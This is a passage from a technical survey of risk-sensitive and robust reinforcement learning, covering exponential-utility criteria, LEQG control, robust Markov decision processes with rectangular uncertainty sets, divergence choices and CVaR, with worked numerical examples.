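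Pr(R ≤ ξ) ≤ (R_max − J(β) + ε/β) / (R_max − ξ) for any ξ below R_max.

For the bet with the true probability of 0.2, the bound on a return of zero is 0.56 at β = 0.5 and 0.20 at β = 0.081.

Two features of the KL divergence limit what such bounds cover. It adds up over time, so the guarantee weakens as trajectories get longer. A divergence of 0.044 per step, for example, becomes 4.4 over 100 independent steps. It is also infinite if the real system can produce an outcome that the nominal model excludes. A nominal model without noise therefore gives no protection, since the opponent has no random outcomes to reweight. Noorani and colleagues trained agents on Cart-Pole, a simulated pole-balancing task, with a pole length of 0.5 and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The ordinary agent deteriorated markedly, and they report that the risk-sensitive one was more robust. But the standard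 Cart-Pole simulator has deterministic dynamics, so a different pole length produces trajectories that were impossible in training. The divergence is then infinite, so the theorem does not explain the improvement they observed.

### Linear systems with Gaussian noise

The linear version of the problem is called linear exponential quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) control. Take the scalar system from the H-infinity game, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and let w be independent normal noise with variance 1. With C the sum of x² + u² over T steps, the controller minimises the long-run value of

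(2/(θT)) log E[exp(θC/2)],

where θ > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion.

For costs, the identity becomes a maximum over Q of E_Q[C] − (2/θ) KL(Q‖P). Shifting the mean of a standard normal variable from 0 to w produces a divergence of w²/2, so the penalty on an opponent who makes this shift is w²/θ. In the H-infinity game, the penalty is γ²w², where γ is the target for the worst-case gain. The two penalties are equal if θ = 1/γ².

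The Riccati equations agree as well. As in the game, let the cost from the next step onwards be P times the square of the next state. Averaging over the noise gives

E[exp(θP(x + u + w)²/2)] = (1 − θP)^(−1/2) · exp(θM(x + u)²/2), with M = P/(1 − θP),

provided that θP is below 1. Substituting θ = 1/γ² turns M into γ²P/(γ² − P), the same M as in the game, and the condition into P < γ². The controller's side of the problem is unchanged, so the optimal gain K is identical, although one derivation averages over random noise and the other assumes an adversary.

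In continuous time, the risk-sensitive problem adds the term θPDDᵀP to the LQR's Riccati equation, where D describes how noise enters the state. In the worst-case interpretation, the opponent can also act only through D, so the controller has no protection against disturbances in directions that the modelled noise cannot reach. *Mixed H2/H∞-Policy Learning Synthesis* (Molu, 2023) uses the modified equation to search for robust controllers from data.

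Many controllers can keep the worst-case gain below a given γ. Glover and Doyle (1988) show in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers* that the risk-sensitive controller is the one that maximises an entropy integral. For the scalar example, this entropy is, up to a positive factor, the average over all frequencies of log(1 − θg²), where g is the loop's gain at each frequency. When θ is small, maximising it amounts to minimising the average of g², which is the LQR problem. As θ grows, the logarithm penalises the highest peak in g more heavily.

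| θ | Optimal K | Ordinary average cost | Exponential criterion per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LQR) | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 |
| 0.25 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 2.32 |
| 0.40 | 0.884 | 1.806 | 3.50 |
| 0.49 | 0.987 | 1.974 | 7.41 |
| 0.50 | none | – | infinite for every controller |

### Why the criterion breaks down

The controller with K = 1 shows why the criterion becomes infinite. It cancels each disturbance one step after it arrives, so a disturbance w adds w² to the cost through the state and another w² through the input. The criterion therefore contains the factor E[exp(θw²)]. The normal density falls off like exp(−w²/2). At θ = 1/2 the exponential cost grows as fast as the density falls, so their product doesn't shrink for large w and the integral diverges.

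Other feedback gains fail at smaller θ, because a linear controller's long-run criterion is infinite once θ exceeds one over the square of its worst-case gain. For the LQR that limit is 0.276. A nonlinear controller can't raise the limit past 1/2, because the backward recursion already searches over all controllers. At θ = 1/2 the recursion's optimal cost per step grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, and at θ = 0.6 the expected exponential cost is infinite even for a three-step problem. The limit θ = 1/2 is equivalent to the game's limit of γ = √2, since θ = 1/γ².

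The breakdown point depends on the tails of the noise. If the density of a disturbance w falls off like exp(−|w|), more slowly than a Gaussian, the expected exponential cost is infinite for every positive θ. If the noise is bounded, a controller such as K = 1 keeps the criterion finite for any θ, but the match with the H-infinity equation no longer holds, because that match relies on the Gaussian integral. A designer who chooses θ close to the limit therefore relies on the tails of the noise model, which are the hardest part to estimate from data.

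### The whole return or one step at a time

This breakdown does not occur in finite Markov decision processes with bounded rewards when the horizon is finite or rewards are discounted. Discounting raises a different problem, because there are two ways to apply the exponential to a discounted return. From here on, γ is again the discount factor.

One way is to apply it once, to the whole return: −(1/β) log E[exp(−β(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …))]. The other is to apply it at every step, which gives the nested entropic criterion

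V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (γ/β) log E[exp(−βV(s′))] }.

Without discounting, the two criteria coincide, because the exponential of a sum is a product and the first reward factors out. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses this to derive a Bellman equation for fixed-length episodes. With discounting, the whole-return criterion multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so the agent treats risks at that time as if its risk parameter were βγᵗ. With γ = 0.9, this parameter falls to about a tenth of β after 22 steps.

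This can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose the earlier bet pays out in ten steps, and the agent can choose a guaranteed 6 at that time instead. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the whole-return criterion values the bet ten steps ahead as highly as a guaranteed 7.78, so the agent plans to take the bet. If it reapplies the criterion when the time comes, the bet is worth 4.49, so it takes the 6. The nested criterion values the bet at 4.49 both times.

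Under the whole-return criterion, an agent can stick to its original plan only if its policy depends on the time as well as the state. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that risk-sensitive criteria often require adding information to the state in this way before dynamic programming applies. Exponential utility is a comparatively easy case because past rewards factor out, so the agent has to track only the time in addition to the original state.

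Each criterion has its own robust counterpart. For the whole return, the KL identity applies to the distribution over entire trajectories. If the policy is deterministic, the divergence between two trajectory distributions is the expected sum of the divergences at each transition. The opponent therefore minimises

E[ Σ γᵗr_t + (1/β) Σ KL_t ],

where KL_t is the divergence at step t. The rewards are discounted but the penalty isn't, so changes to the model become less and less worthwhile for the opponent as time passes. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, established this kind of equivalence between the expected exponential utility of the cumulative cost and a worst case with a KL penalty.

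The nested criterion corresponds to a penalty that is discounted too. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove that it has the same value functions as the problem in which the agent maximises, and the opponent minimises,

E[ Σ γᵗ( r_t + (γ/β) KL_t ) ].

This is called a soft robust Markov decision process because the opponent may choose any transition probabilities, subject to a penalty. Both sides have optimal strategies that do not change over time. The theorem also covers other convex risk measures, each with its own penalty. A penalty that is zero inside a set of transition probabilities and infinite outside it gives the hard uncertainty sets of ordinary robust Markov decision processes.

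The exact definition matters when the policy is random. Zhang, Hu and Li take a plain average over the policy's actions and apply the risk measure only to the transitions, so the opponent can reweight only the transitions. Noorani and colleagues apply the risk measure to whole trajectories, which lets the opponent also reweight the policy's random actions.

### The price of learning

Estimating these criteria from samples is harder than estimating a mean. Ordinary Q-learning replaces the expectation over next states with a single observed state s′. In the nested equation, the same substitution makes the logarithm cancel the exponential and leaves V(s′), so the update is risk-neutral. Algorithms avoid this by learning the expectation of the exponential before taking the logarithm.

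When rare events affect that expectation, an agent needs many episodes to learn it. Suppose an episode normally returns 10 but returns 0 with probability e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent. At β = 0.5, this lowers the criterion from 10 to 8.6, yet the agent sees the bad outcome only about once in 150 episodes. If the normal return is 40 and the probability of returning 0 is e⁻²⁰, the criterion falls by the same 1.4, but the bad outcome occurs only about once in 485 million episodes.

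Fei and colleagues show that this cost is unavoidable in general. They measure regret, the total shortfall from the optimal value during learning, for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. With S states, A actions and T steps in total, their Q-learning algorithm has a regret of at most about

λ(|β|H²) · √(H⁴SAT), with λ(u) = (e³ᵘ − 1)/u,

ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound that grows exponentially in |β| and H for any algorithm whose regret grows like √T. The value functions always lie between 0 and H, so the exponential is not an artefact of the units.

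The upper bound quickly becomes useless as |β| grows. With H = 10, λ is 19 at |β| = 0.01 and about a trillion at |β| = 0.1, which puts the upper bound far above the trivial bound of H per episode for any realistic number of episodes. Fei and co-authors published improved bounds in 2021, so the trillion overstates the difficulty, but the lower bound shows that the exponential can't be removed entirely.

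A similar factor appears when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Zhang, Hu and Li bound the error of their algorithm for the soft robust problem by a term proportional to (1/β)e^(β/(1−γ)). The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this term. With γ = 0.99, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the bound on the number of samples by about 660,000. They don't know whether this dependence is intrinsic to their setting, and they advise keeping β on the scale of 1 − γ. Their guarantee also requires that the data cover every state and action the agent might reach under perturbed dynamics.

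Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, face another obstacle. The gradient is an average over trajectories from the opponent's worst-case model, but the agent can sample only from the nominal model. Zhang, Hu and Li prove that gradient ascent finds the optimal policy in a finite problem if every state is visited with positive probability, but their proof assumes the exact gradient.

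Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to problems that continue indefinitely. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives two Q-learning-style algorithms for discounted rewards. One tracks the expectation of the exponential with a fast-moving estimate and updates Q more slowly. The other learns the exponentiated value directly. Both converge with probability one to the solution of the nested equation. The paper also equates this solution with the exponential of the whole discounted return, but the delayed bet is a counterexample.

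In their example, a safe action pays 0, and a risky action pays 1 but has a 1 percent chance of leading to a state that pays −10 forever. With γ = 0.9, the risk-neutral agent takes the risky action because it is worth 0.917 and the safe one 0.826. At a risk parameter of 0.1, the risky action is worth −47.6 and the safe one 0. By the KL identity, the opponent has raised the chance of reaching the −10 state from 1 percent to 99.6 percent.

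Thoppe and colleagues prove that the error of the algorithm with two speeds shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n after n updates. This rate requires independent samples of state-action pairs from a simulator, whereas the convergence result also covers data from a single run. They prove a rate for the other algorithm only in a one-dimensional case. These results are consistent with the lower bound of Fei and colleagues, because the constants in front of the rate can still be exponentially large.

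Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, treat the long-run average cost without discounting. The Bellman equation then becomes an eigenvalue problem,

λQ(s, a) = exp(αc(s, a)) · E[min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where c is the cost, α the risk parameter and (log λ)/α the optimal risk-sensitive cost per step. Their algorithms learn from a single trajectory and need about 1/ε² samples for an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. By duality, the result also holds for a robust problem with a KL penalty. It requires that every policy can eventually reach every state, and its function approximation essentially groups states into clusters that share a value.

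The constants grow exponentially with α times J, where J is the number of steps after which repeated updates are certain to bring two different estimates closer together. For Q-learning, the upper bound on J can grow exponentially with the number of states.

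## Robust Markov decision processes

The soft robust problem of Zhang, Hu and Li penalizes an opponent for every change to the transition probabilities. In a robust Markov decision process, the opponent can choose any transition probabilities within a fixed set without penalty. Satia and Lave proposed this model in 1973. Two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, gave it the form that most later work builds on.

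A transition kernel P lists the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for every state and action. The designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of kernels and solves

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The agent commits to a policy π, and the adversary then picks the kernel that is worst for that policy. If the true kernel lies in 𝒫, the policy's expected return can't fall below the value of this problem. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) extends the guarantee to sets built from data. If the set contains the true kernel with a probability of 95 percent, the policy's expected return is at least its computed worst-case return with at least that probability. But the set must cover every distribution in the kernel at once. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 distributions, and the simplest way to cover all of them with 95 percent confidence is to cover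 each one with 99.99 percent confidence, which makes every individual set large.

### The robust Bellman operator

Solving the problem state by state requires an assumption about 𝒫. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary picks the distribution for each state and action from a separate set 𝒫(s, a), and its choice in one place doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. The robust Bellman operator T then turns a guess V for the state values into a new guess:

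(TV)(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) }.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. Ignoring the reward and the discount, the ordinary backup is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. An adversary who may move 0.1 of the probability shifts it from the good state to the bad one, and the backup becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. If a second action leads with certainty to a state worth 8.5, the ordinary agent prefers the first action and the robust agent prefers the second. With more than two next states, this adversary moves probability from the most valuable states to the least valuable one.

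The operator is a γ-contraction, meaning it multiplies the largest difference between any two value functions by at most γ. To see why, let V and W be value functions that differ by at most d in every state.

1. For a fixed action and a fixed distribution p, the averages Σ p(s′)V(s′) and Σ p(s′)W(s′) differ by at most d, because the probabilities sum to 1. After discounting, the difference is at most γd.
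2. Let p* be the adversary's best choice against W. Against V, p* produces at most γd more than it does against W, and the adversary's best choice against V produces no more than p* does. The minimum under V therefore exceeds the minimum under W by at most γd. Swapping V and W gives the same bound in the other direction.
3. The same argument applies to the agent's maximum over actions, so TV and TW differ by at most γd in every state.

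T therefore has exactly one fixed point V*, and applying T repeatedly to any starting guess converges to it. None of the three steps used rectangularity. Grand-Clément points out that T is a contraction for any compact set of kernels, and that rectangularity makes V* equal to the worst-case return of a real policy. For a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its "actions" are distributions and its reward is the agent's loss. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose its distributions in each state independently of the other states, just as one can choose actions in an ordinary process, so a single kernel is the worst one from every starting state.

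Under (s,a)-rectangularity, a policy that picks the maximising action in each state is optimal among all policies, including those that use the whole history. It is stationary (it depends only on the current state) and deterministic.

The contraction also bounds the number of iterations. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting guess of zero, Grand-Clément's bound guarantees values accurate to 0.01 after 70 iterations for γ = 0.9 and 922 for γ = 0.99. The policy derived from these values can fall short of the optimum by up to 0.18 for γ = 0.9 and 1.98 for γ = 0.99. If linear inequalities describe the uncertainty sets, each iteration solves one small linear program per state and action. For a fixed discount factor, the total computation needed to reach a given accuracy is therefore polynomial in the size of the problem.

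### When the best policy must randomise

In an s-rectangular set, the adversary still chooses separately in each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. Such a set can model a single unknown cause that helps one action and harms another. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem developed the theory in 2013.

Grand-Clément gives an example with γ = ½ that amounts to a room with two exits. Leaving by exit 1 is worth 1, leaving by exit 2 is worth 2, and a failed attempt pays nothing and costs one step. Exit 1 opens with probability p and exit 2 with probability 1 − p, where the adversary picks p. An agent that always tries exit 1 faces p = 0 and never gets out, and one that always tries exit 2 faces p = 1. Both policies are worth 0. If the agent tries exit 1 with probability x, its return is

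4(1 − x)/(2 − x) when p = 0, and 2x/(1 + x) when p = 1.

The two are equal at x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73, which guarantees the agent at least 0.845. Randomising helps because the adversary has to fix both probabilities before seeing which exit the agent tries. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary could block both exits, and every policy would have a worst-case value of 0.

The example also explains why the complexity result above concerns approximate solutions. Its inputs are all simple fractions, but the best x is irrational, so no algorithm that outputs fractions can return it exactly. The agent rarely needs to mix many actions. If the adversary can vary the probabilities in a state in k independent directions, mixing k + 1 actions there is enough. In this example the only direction is p, so k = 1, and the agent mixes two actions.

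For s-rectangular sets, a stationary policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A second example, also adapted from Grand-Clément, shows what can happen without convexity. An agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and both rooms lead back to the start. The adversary decides beforehand which door leads to the reward. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy is to toss a coin every time, which earns 2.37. If the agent instead tosses a coin only the first time and uses what it finds to choose the rewarding door from then on, it earns 4.29.

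If the designer makes the set convex, the adversary can also choose a kernel in which each door leads to the paying room with probability one half, independently on every visit. This replaces a fixed unknown fact with fresh randomness, so the robust agent learns nothing useful by exploring, and the value drops to 2.37 for every policy. Bayesian reinforcement learning instead treats the fact as fixed and carries a belief about the doors from one visit to the next.

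### How conservative rectangular sets are

Suppose an agent has to survive ten steps. The nominal model gives a survival probability of 0.9 per step, and the adversary may lower it by 0.1.

| Adversary | Probability of surviving ten steps |
|---|---|
| None (nominal model) | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 |
| May strike once | 0.9⁹ × 0.8 = 0.310 |
| May strike at every step | 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 |

A rectangular set that treats each step as a separate state produces the last row, because the adversary's choice at one step does not limit its choice at the next. If the agent could take a guaranteed 0.25 instead of the task, it would choose the task under the first two models and the 0.25 under the third.

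Whether 0.107 is too pessimistic depends on where the error comes from. If the ten steps pass through ten different states, and the designer estimated each survival probability from separate data, the ten estimates are very unlikely to all be too high by the full 0.1. If each had a 5 percent chance of such an error, all ten would have it about once in ten trillion cases. But if the agent visits the same state ten times, or one worn part affects every step, the same error applies at every step and 0.107 is the right answer.

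Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, argue that rectangular sets can be very conservative, especially when the transition probabilities in different states depend on a few common factors, as they do in many applications. With a rectangular set, the adversary can give such a factor a high value in one state and a low value in another, although the factor has only one true value.

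Designers can respond by shrinking the set. In the survival task, an adversary limited to about 0.0105 per step also brings the probability to 0.310. But the smaller set excludes the single large strike, so the match is specific to this task and may not hold for another policy. A more faithful model adds the number of remaining strikes to the state. With n steps to go and one strike left, the worst-case survival probability is the smaller of 0.9 times its value with n − 1 steps left and 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. This recursion gives 0.310. Sets with such a budget are called "lightning does not strike twice" sets. Shie Mannor and co-authors generalised them in 2016 to k-rectangular sets, which Goyal and Grand-Clement list among the cases that can be solved efficiently.

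A rectangular set is pessimistic, but it protects against dynamics that change over time. Suppose the adversary may pick a new kernel from 𝒫 at every step after seeing the current state and action. Grand-Clément proves that the adversary gains nothing from this freedom if 𝒫 is (s,a)-rectangular. If 𝒫 isn't (s,a)-rectangular, the problem is equivalent to one with a constant kernel from the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains 𝒫. The rectangular set is therefore the right one for a machine whose faults come and go in this way.

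### Why general sets are hard

Wiesemann and co-authors proved that the robust problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every instance. Even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard when the set is convex.

Grand-Clément adapts a short proof by Joel Goh and co-authors. The adapted proof uses a map of towns connected by one-way roads. The agent has no actions to choose from and moves along the roads at random, with probabilities picked by the adversary. The probabilities must add up to 1 over the roads leaving each town, as in any kernel, and also over the roads entering it. The agent starts in one town and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there, so the adversary tries to keep it away for as long as possible.

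The second condition prevents the adversary from trapping the agent elsewhere and limits the average time between visits to the number of towns, N. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γᴺ). The adversary reaches this minimum only if the agent always comes back after exactly N steps, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is a classic NP-hard problem, and computing the worst-case return would settle it. With ten towns and γ = 0.9, the trip exists exactly when that return equals 1.535. A few linear equations describe the uncertainty set, but it is hard to handle because the condition on incoming roads links the adversary's choices in different towns.

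A set with only two kernels avoids this difficulty, since one can evaluate a policy under both and take the lower return. But finding the best policy against the worse of the two kernels is NP-hard in general. A designer who wants to protect against a short list of scenarios therefore can't count on computing an exact solution, although a list has the advantage of containing only models the designer considers possible.

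### Only rectangular sets fit dynamic programming

These hardness results don't rule out special sets that are tractable without being rectangular. The search for such sets has a limit, as a simplified version of an example from Grand-Clément shows. An agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and acts for one step. In A it receives 1 − p on average, whatever it does. In B it can pass and receive 0, or bet and receive 2p − 1 on average. The adversary picks a single p between 0 and 1 that applies in both states.

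The robust Bellman operator looks at each state separately. In A the worst case is p = 1, which makes the state worth 0. In B the worst case for a bet is p = 0, so the agent passes, and this state is worth 0 as well. The average of the two is 0. Yet an agent that bets half of the time in B earns

½ · [(1 − p) + ½(2p − 1)] = ¼

for every p, because the two risks cancel. The operator misses this hedge, since it assumes that p can be 1 in A and 0 in B. The best policy also depends on the start: an agent that knows it will begin in B should always pass.

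Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, trace the problem to a condition they call simultaneous solvability. A Bellman equation gives the right answer only if one kernel in the set is the worst in all states at the same time. They prove that only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets meet this condition for all rewards. The 2026 monograph extends the result from evaluating a policy to finding the best one. For a compact convex set, the fixed point of T gives the correct optimum for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. The set must also be s-rectangular to guarantee that one policy is optimal from every starting distribution. A non-rectangular set can still work for particular rewards.

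The main non-rectangular proposal illustrates this. Goyal and Grand-Clement write each distribution as a mixture of r factors,

P(· | s, a) = u₁(s, a)w₁ + … + uᵣ(s, a)wᵣ.

The weights u are known, but each factor wᵢ is an unknown distribution over next states, which the adversary picks from that factor's own set. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, a stationary, deterministic policy is optimal and can be computed efficiently. The adversary then chooses every factor to favor next states with low values. The same wᵢ is therefore worst in every state, and no conflict like the one between A and B arises.

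If the reward also depends on the next state, different states can call for different factors. In an ordinary Markov decision process, averaging the reward over next states removes this dependence, but here the average depends on the unknown kernel. Grand-Clément gives an example with a single factor in which every optimal policy uses the history, because the agent's reward depends on the next state and it can learn the transition probabilities from the transitions it observes.

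If the same factors are worst in every state, an adversary gains nothing from choosing them separately in each state. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove more generally that, when the reward doesn't depend on the next state, any non-rectangular set that is compatible with dynamic programming gives policies the same worst-case returns as some rectangular set. In two numerical examples in Goyal and Grand-Clement's paper, the factor model produced policies with better nominal and worst-case returns than an s-rectangular model. This improvement must come from a better choice of the set's size and shape, not from coupling the states itself, because the smallest rectangular set containing the factor model would have done equally well.

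A designer who wants to model coupled errors and benefit from the coupling therefore cannot use the plain Bellman equation. Options include adding information to the state, as with the strike budget, and accepting an approximate solution.

### The choice of divergence

Most applications build 𝒫(s, a) as a ball around the nominal distribution p, containing every q whose distance from p is at most some radius. Four distances are common:

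- Total variation is half the sum of |q(s′) − p(s′)|, which equals the amount of probability that the adversary moves.
- The chi-square divergence is the sum of (q(s′) − p(s′))²/p(s′), so changing a rare outcome by a given amount costs more.
- The KL divergence is the one behind the exponential criterion.
- The Wasserstein distance multiplies each amount of probability by the distance over which the adversary moves it, so it requires a measure of how far apart two states are.

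The backup with values 10 and 0 shows how much the choice matters. The radii of the first three balls in the table are set so that the backup is 8 when the nominal probability of the bad state is 0.1. The other columns use the same radii with a rarer bad state. For the Wasserstein ball, the bad state is five units from the good one.

| Ball | Radius | Bad state has probability 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
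| None (nominal) | – | 9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 8 | 8.9 | 9 |
| Chi-square | 0.111 | 8 | 9.57 | 10 |
| KL | 0.044 | 8 | 9.48 | 10 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 9.8 |

Total variation always subtracts 1, however implausible the bad state is. This is safe but can be very pessimistic, because the adversary can send the agent to the worst state in the problem from anywhere. Like the KL ball, the chi-square ball keeps an outcome impossible if its nominal probability is zero. The Wasserstein ball allows new outcomes but limits how much probability can move to distant ones. That suits physical systems, where a small model error usually leads to a nearby state, but the result depends on the chosen measure of distance. If the bad state were one unit away instead of five, the Wasserstein row would match the total variation row.

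Computation is rarely the deciding factor, because fast algorithms exist for robust backups whose uncertainty sets are total variation, KL and several related balls, in both (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular form.

In the related distributionally robust Markov decision process, the kernel is random, and the adversary picks its distribution from a set, often a Wasserstein ball around a few estimated kernels. If a new kernel is drawn at every step, independently in each state, and the agent never observes the draw, only the average kernel matters. Grand-Clément proves that the problem then reduces to an ordinary robust one with an s-rectangular set of average kernels, if this set is compact and convex.

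### How much data robustness costs

An agent that doesn't know the nominal kernel has to estimate it from samples. The cleanest setting is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, finding an ordinary policy within ε of the optimum takes on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In 2023, Laixi Shi and co-authors compared this with the number needed to find a nearly optimal robust policy for (s,a)-rectangular balls. For total variation with radius σ, the requirement is

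SA / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · ε²),

which is never larger than the ordinary one. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it is ten times smaller.

The reason is that the adversary reduces the differences in value between states. From any state, it can send a share σ of the probability to the worst state at every step, so even the best state is worth at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)) more than the worst. In the example this range is about 9, compared with up to 100 without the adversary, and values that vary less are easier to estimate. The comparison makes the robust problem look somewhat easier than it is, since an error of the same absolute size matters more when the values span a smaller range. If ε is instead a fixed share of the range, the robust problem in this example needs about twelve times as many samples as the ordinary one.

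For chi-square balls, Shi and co-authors found that the robust problem can require far more data than the ordinary one at the same ε. Rare disasters are one source of difficulty. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100, except that with a probability of 1 in 10,000 it leads to a state worth 0. A chi-square adversary with radius 1 can raise that probability to about 1 percent, which lowers the backup from 99.99 to 98.99. But a thousand samples miss the disaster in 90 percent of cases. The estimated model then gives it probability zero, which the adversary can't raise, so the agent computes a robust backup of 100. The error is 1.01, about a hundred times the error of 0.01 in the ordinary backup.

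With total variation and σ = 0.1, the same missing observation changes the robust backup only from 89.99 to 90, because the adversary can move 0.1 of the probability to the bad state whether or not that state appears in the data. The total variation ball, which needs the least data, thus also relies least on the data about rare events.

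## Conditional value at risk in sequential decisions

In a robust Markov decision process, a policy's value is its expected return in the worst model. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α uses a single model and averages the return over only the worst fraction α of cases, such as the worst 10 percent when α = 0.1. At α = 1 it equals the mean, and as α falls towards zero it approaches the worst possible return.

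### Definition and coherence

Take the earlier bet that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The worst 20 percent of cases consist of all the zeros and an equal share of tens, so the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 5. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give two equivalent formulas. One of them is variational:

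CVaR_α(R) = max over z of { z − (1/α) · E[max(z − R, 0)] }.

Here z is a target return, and the formula subtracts from it the expected shortfall below z, divided by α. The best target is the value at risk, which is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the bet, the value at risk is 10 and the expected shortfall below it is 1, so the formula gives 10 − 1/0.2 = 5.

The other formula is a worst case:

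CVaR_α(R) = min over Q of E_Q[R], where Q may give no outcome more than 1/α times its probability under P.

At α = 0.2, an opponent can multiply the probability of the bad outcome by five, from 0.1 to 0.5, which again gives an expected return of 5. Exponential utility penalizes the opponent for every change to the probabilities, whereas CVaR allows any change that multiplies no probability by more than a fixed factor.

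CVaR is a coherent risk measure, a notion that Philippe Artzner and co-authors introduced in 1999. Yu and Shen (2023), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, list the four properties that define it:

- Monotonicity: a gamble that pays at least as much as another in every case has at least as high a value.
- Translation invariance: adding a guaranteed amount raises the value by that amount.
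- Positive homogeneity: doubling every payoff doubles the value.
- Convexity: a mix of two gambles is no riskier than the average of their separate risks. (The inequality that Yu and Shen print fits losses. For rewards it has to be reversed.)

The exponential criterion is not positively homogeneous. Raising the larger payoff of the bet from 10 to 100 barely changed the criterion's value at β = 0.5, but it raises the CVaR at α = 0.2 from 5 to 50.

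Value at risk is not convex, so diversifying can increase it. Suppose two independent loans each lose 1 with probability 0.04. At the 5 percent level, the value at risk of either loan is a loss of 0. An investor who puts half the money into each loses at least 0.5 with probability 0.078, so the value at risk of the mix is a loss of 0.5. The CVaR at the same level falls from 0.8 for either loan to 0.52 for the mix.

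### Static and nested CVaR

In a sequential problem, one can apply CVaR once to the total return, which gives the static version, or at every step to the value of what follows, which gives the nested version. The two can differ widely. Suppose an agent goes through two independent steps and loses 1 in each with probability 0.1. The total loss is 2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.18 and 0 otherwise. The worst 10 percent of cases contain all the double losses and 9 percentage points of single losses, so the static CVaR of the loss is

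(0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1.

The nested calculation starts with the second step. The worst 10 percent of cases at that step are exactly those in which the agent loses, so the step's CVaR is 1 whatever happened before. The first step adds another 1, which makes the nested CVaR 2, the worst possible total. That total occurs once in a hundred runs. With ten such steps, the expected loss is 1, the static CVaR is 2.85 and the nested CVaR is 10, although the chance of losing all ten times is one in ten billion.

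Nested CVaR is the value of a robust Markov decision process with an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set, in which the adversary can multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α at every step. It therefore has the same strengths and pessimism as other robust models with such sets. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, note that nested objectives are harder to interpret and often produce overly conservative policies, while static CVaR directly measures the tail of the total return.

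### Time consistency and memory

Static CVaR has its own drawback. An agent that reapplies it after the first step can abandon its original plan. Suppose the agent can avoid the second gamble by paying a fee of 0.5. Before the first step, always gambling has a static CVaR of 1.1 at the 10 percent level and always paying has one of 1.5, so the agent plans to gamble. After the first step, the remaining gamble has a CVaR of 1, so the agent pays the fee instead, whether or not it has already lost.

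Yu and Shen's definition of time consistency rules this out. If two plans give the same rewards up to some later stage, and one is at least as good as the other when judged from that stage, it must also be at least as good when judged from any earlier stage. Nested CVaR satisfies the definition. It assigns a loss of 1.5 to always paying and 2 to always gambling, so paying the fee is the better choice at both times. The drawback is that paying the fee raises the expected total loss from 0.2 to 0.6 and the average loss in the worst tenth of runs from 1.1 to 1.5.

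A policy that is optimal for static CVaR may also need to remember past rewards. At the 20 percent level, the same problem gives the following results:

| After no loss | After a loss | Static CVaR of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Gamble | 1.0 |
| Pay | Pay | 1.0 |
| Pay | Gamble | 0.8 |
| Gamble | Pay | 1.2 |

The best policy pays the fee only if it has lost nothing so far. A run that begins with a loss is already among the worst fifth, so any further losses count in full, and the gamble is better because it loses 0.1 on average while the fee is 0.5. If the run begins without a loss, a later loss of 1 would push it into the worst fifth, and the fee is worth paying to prevent that. The agent is in the same state in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the current state can't do better than 1.0.

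### CVaR as a shared perturbation budget

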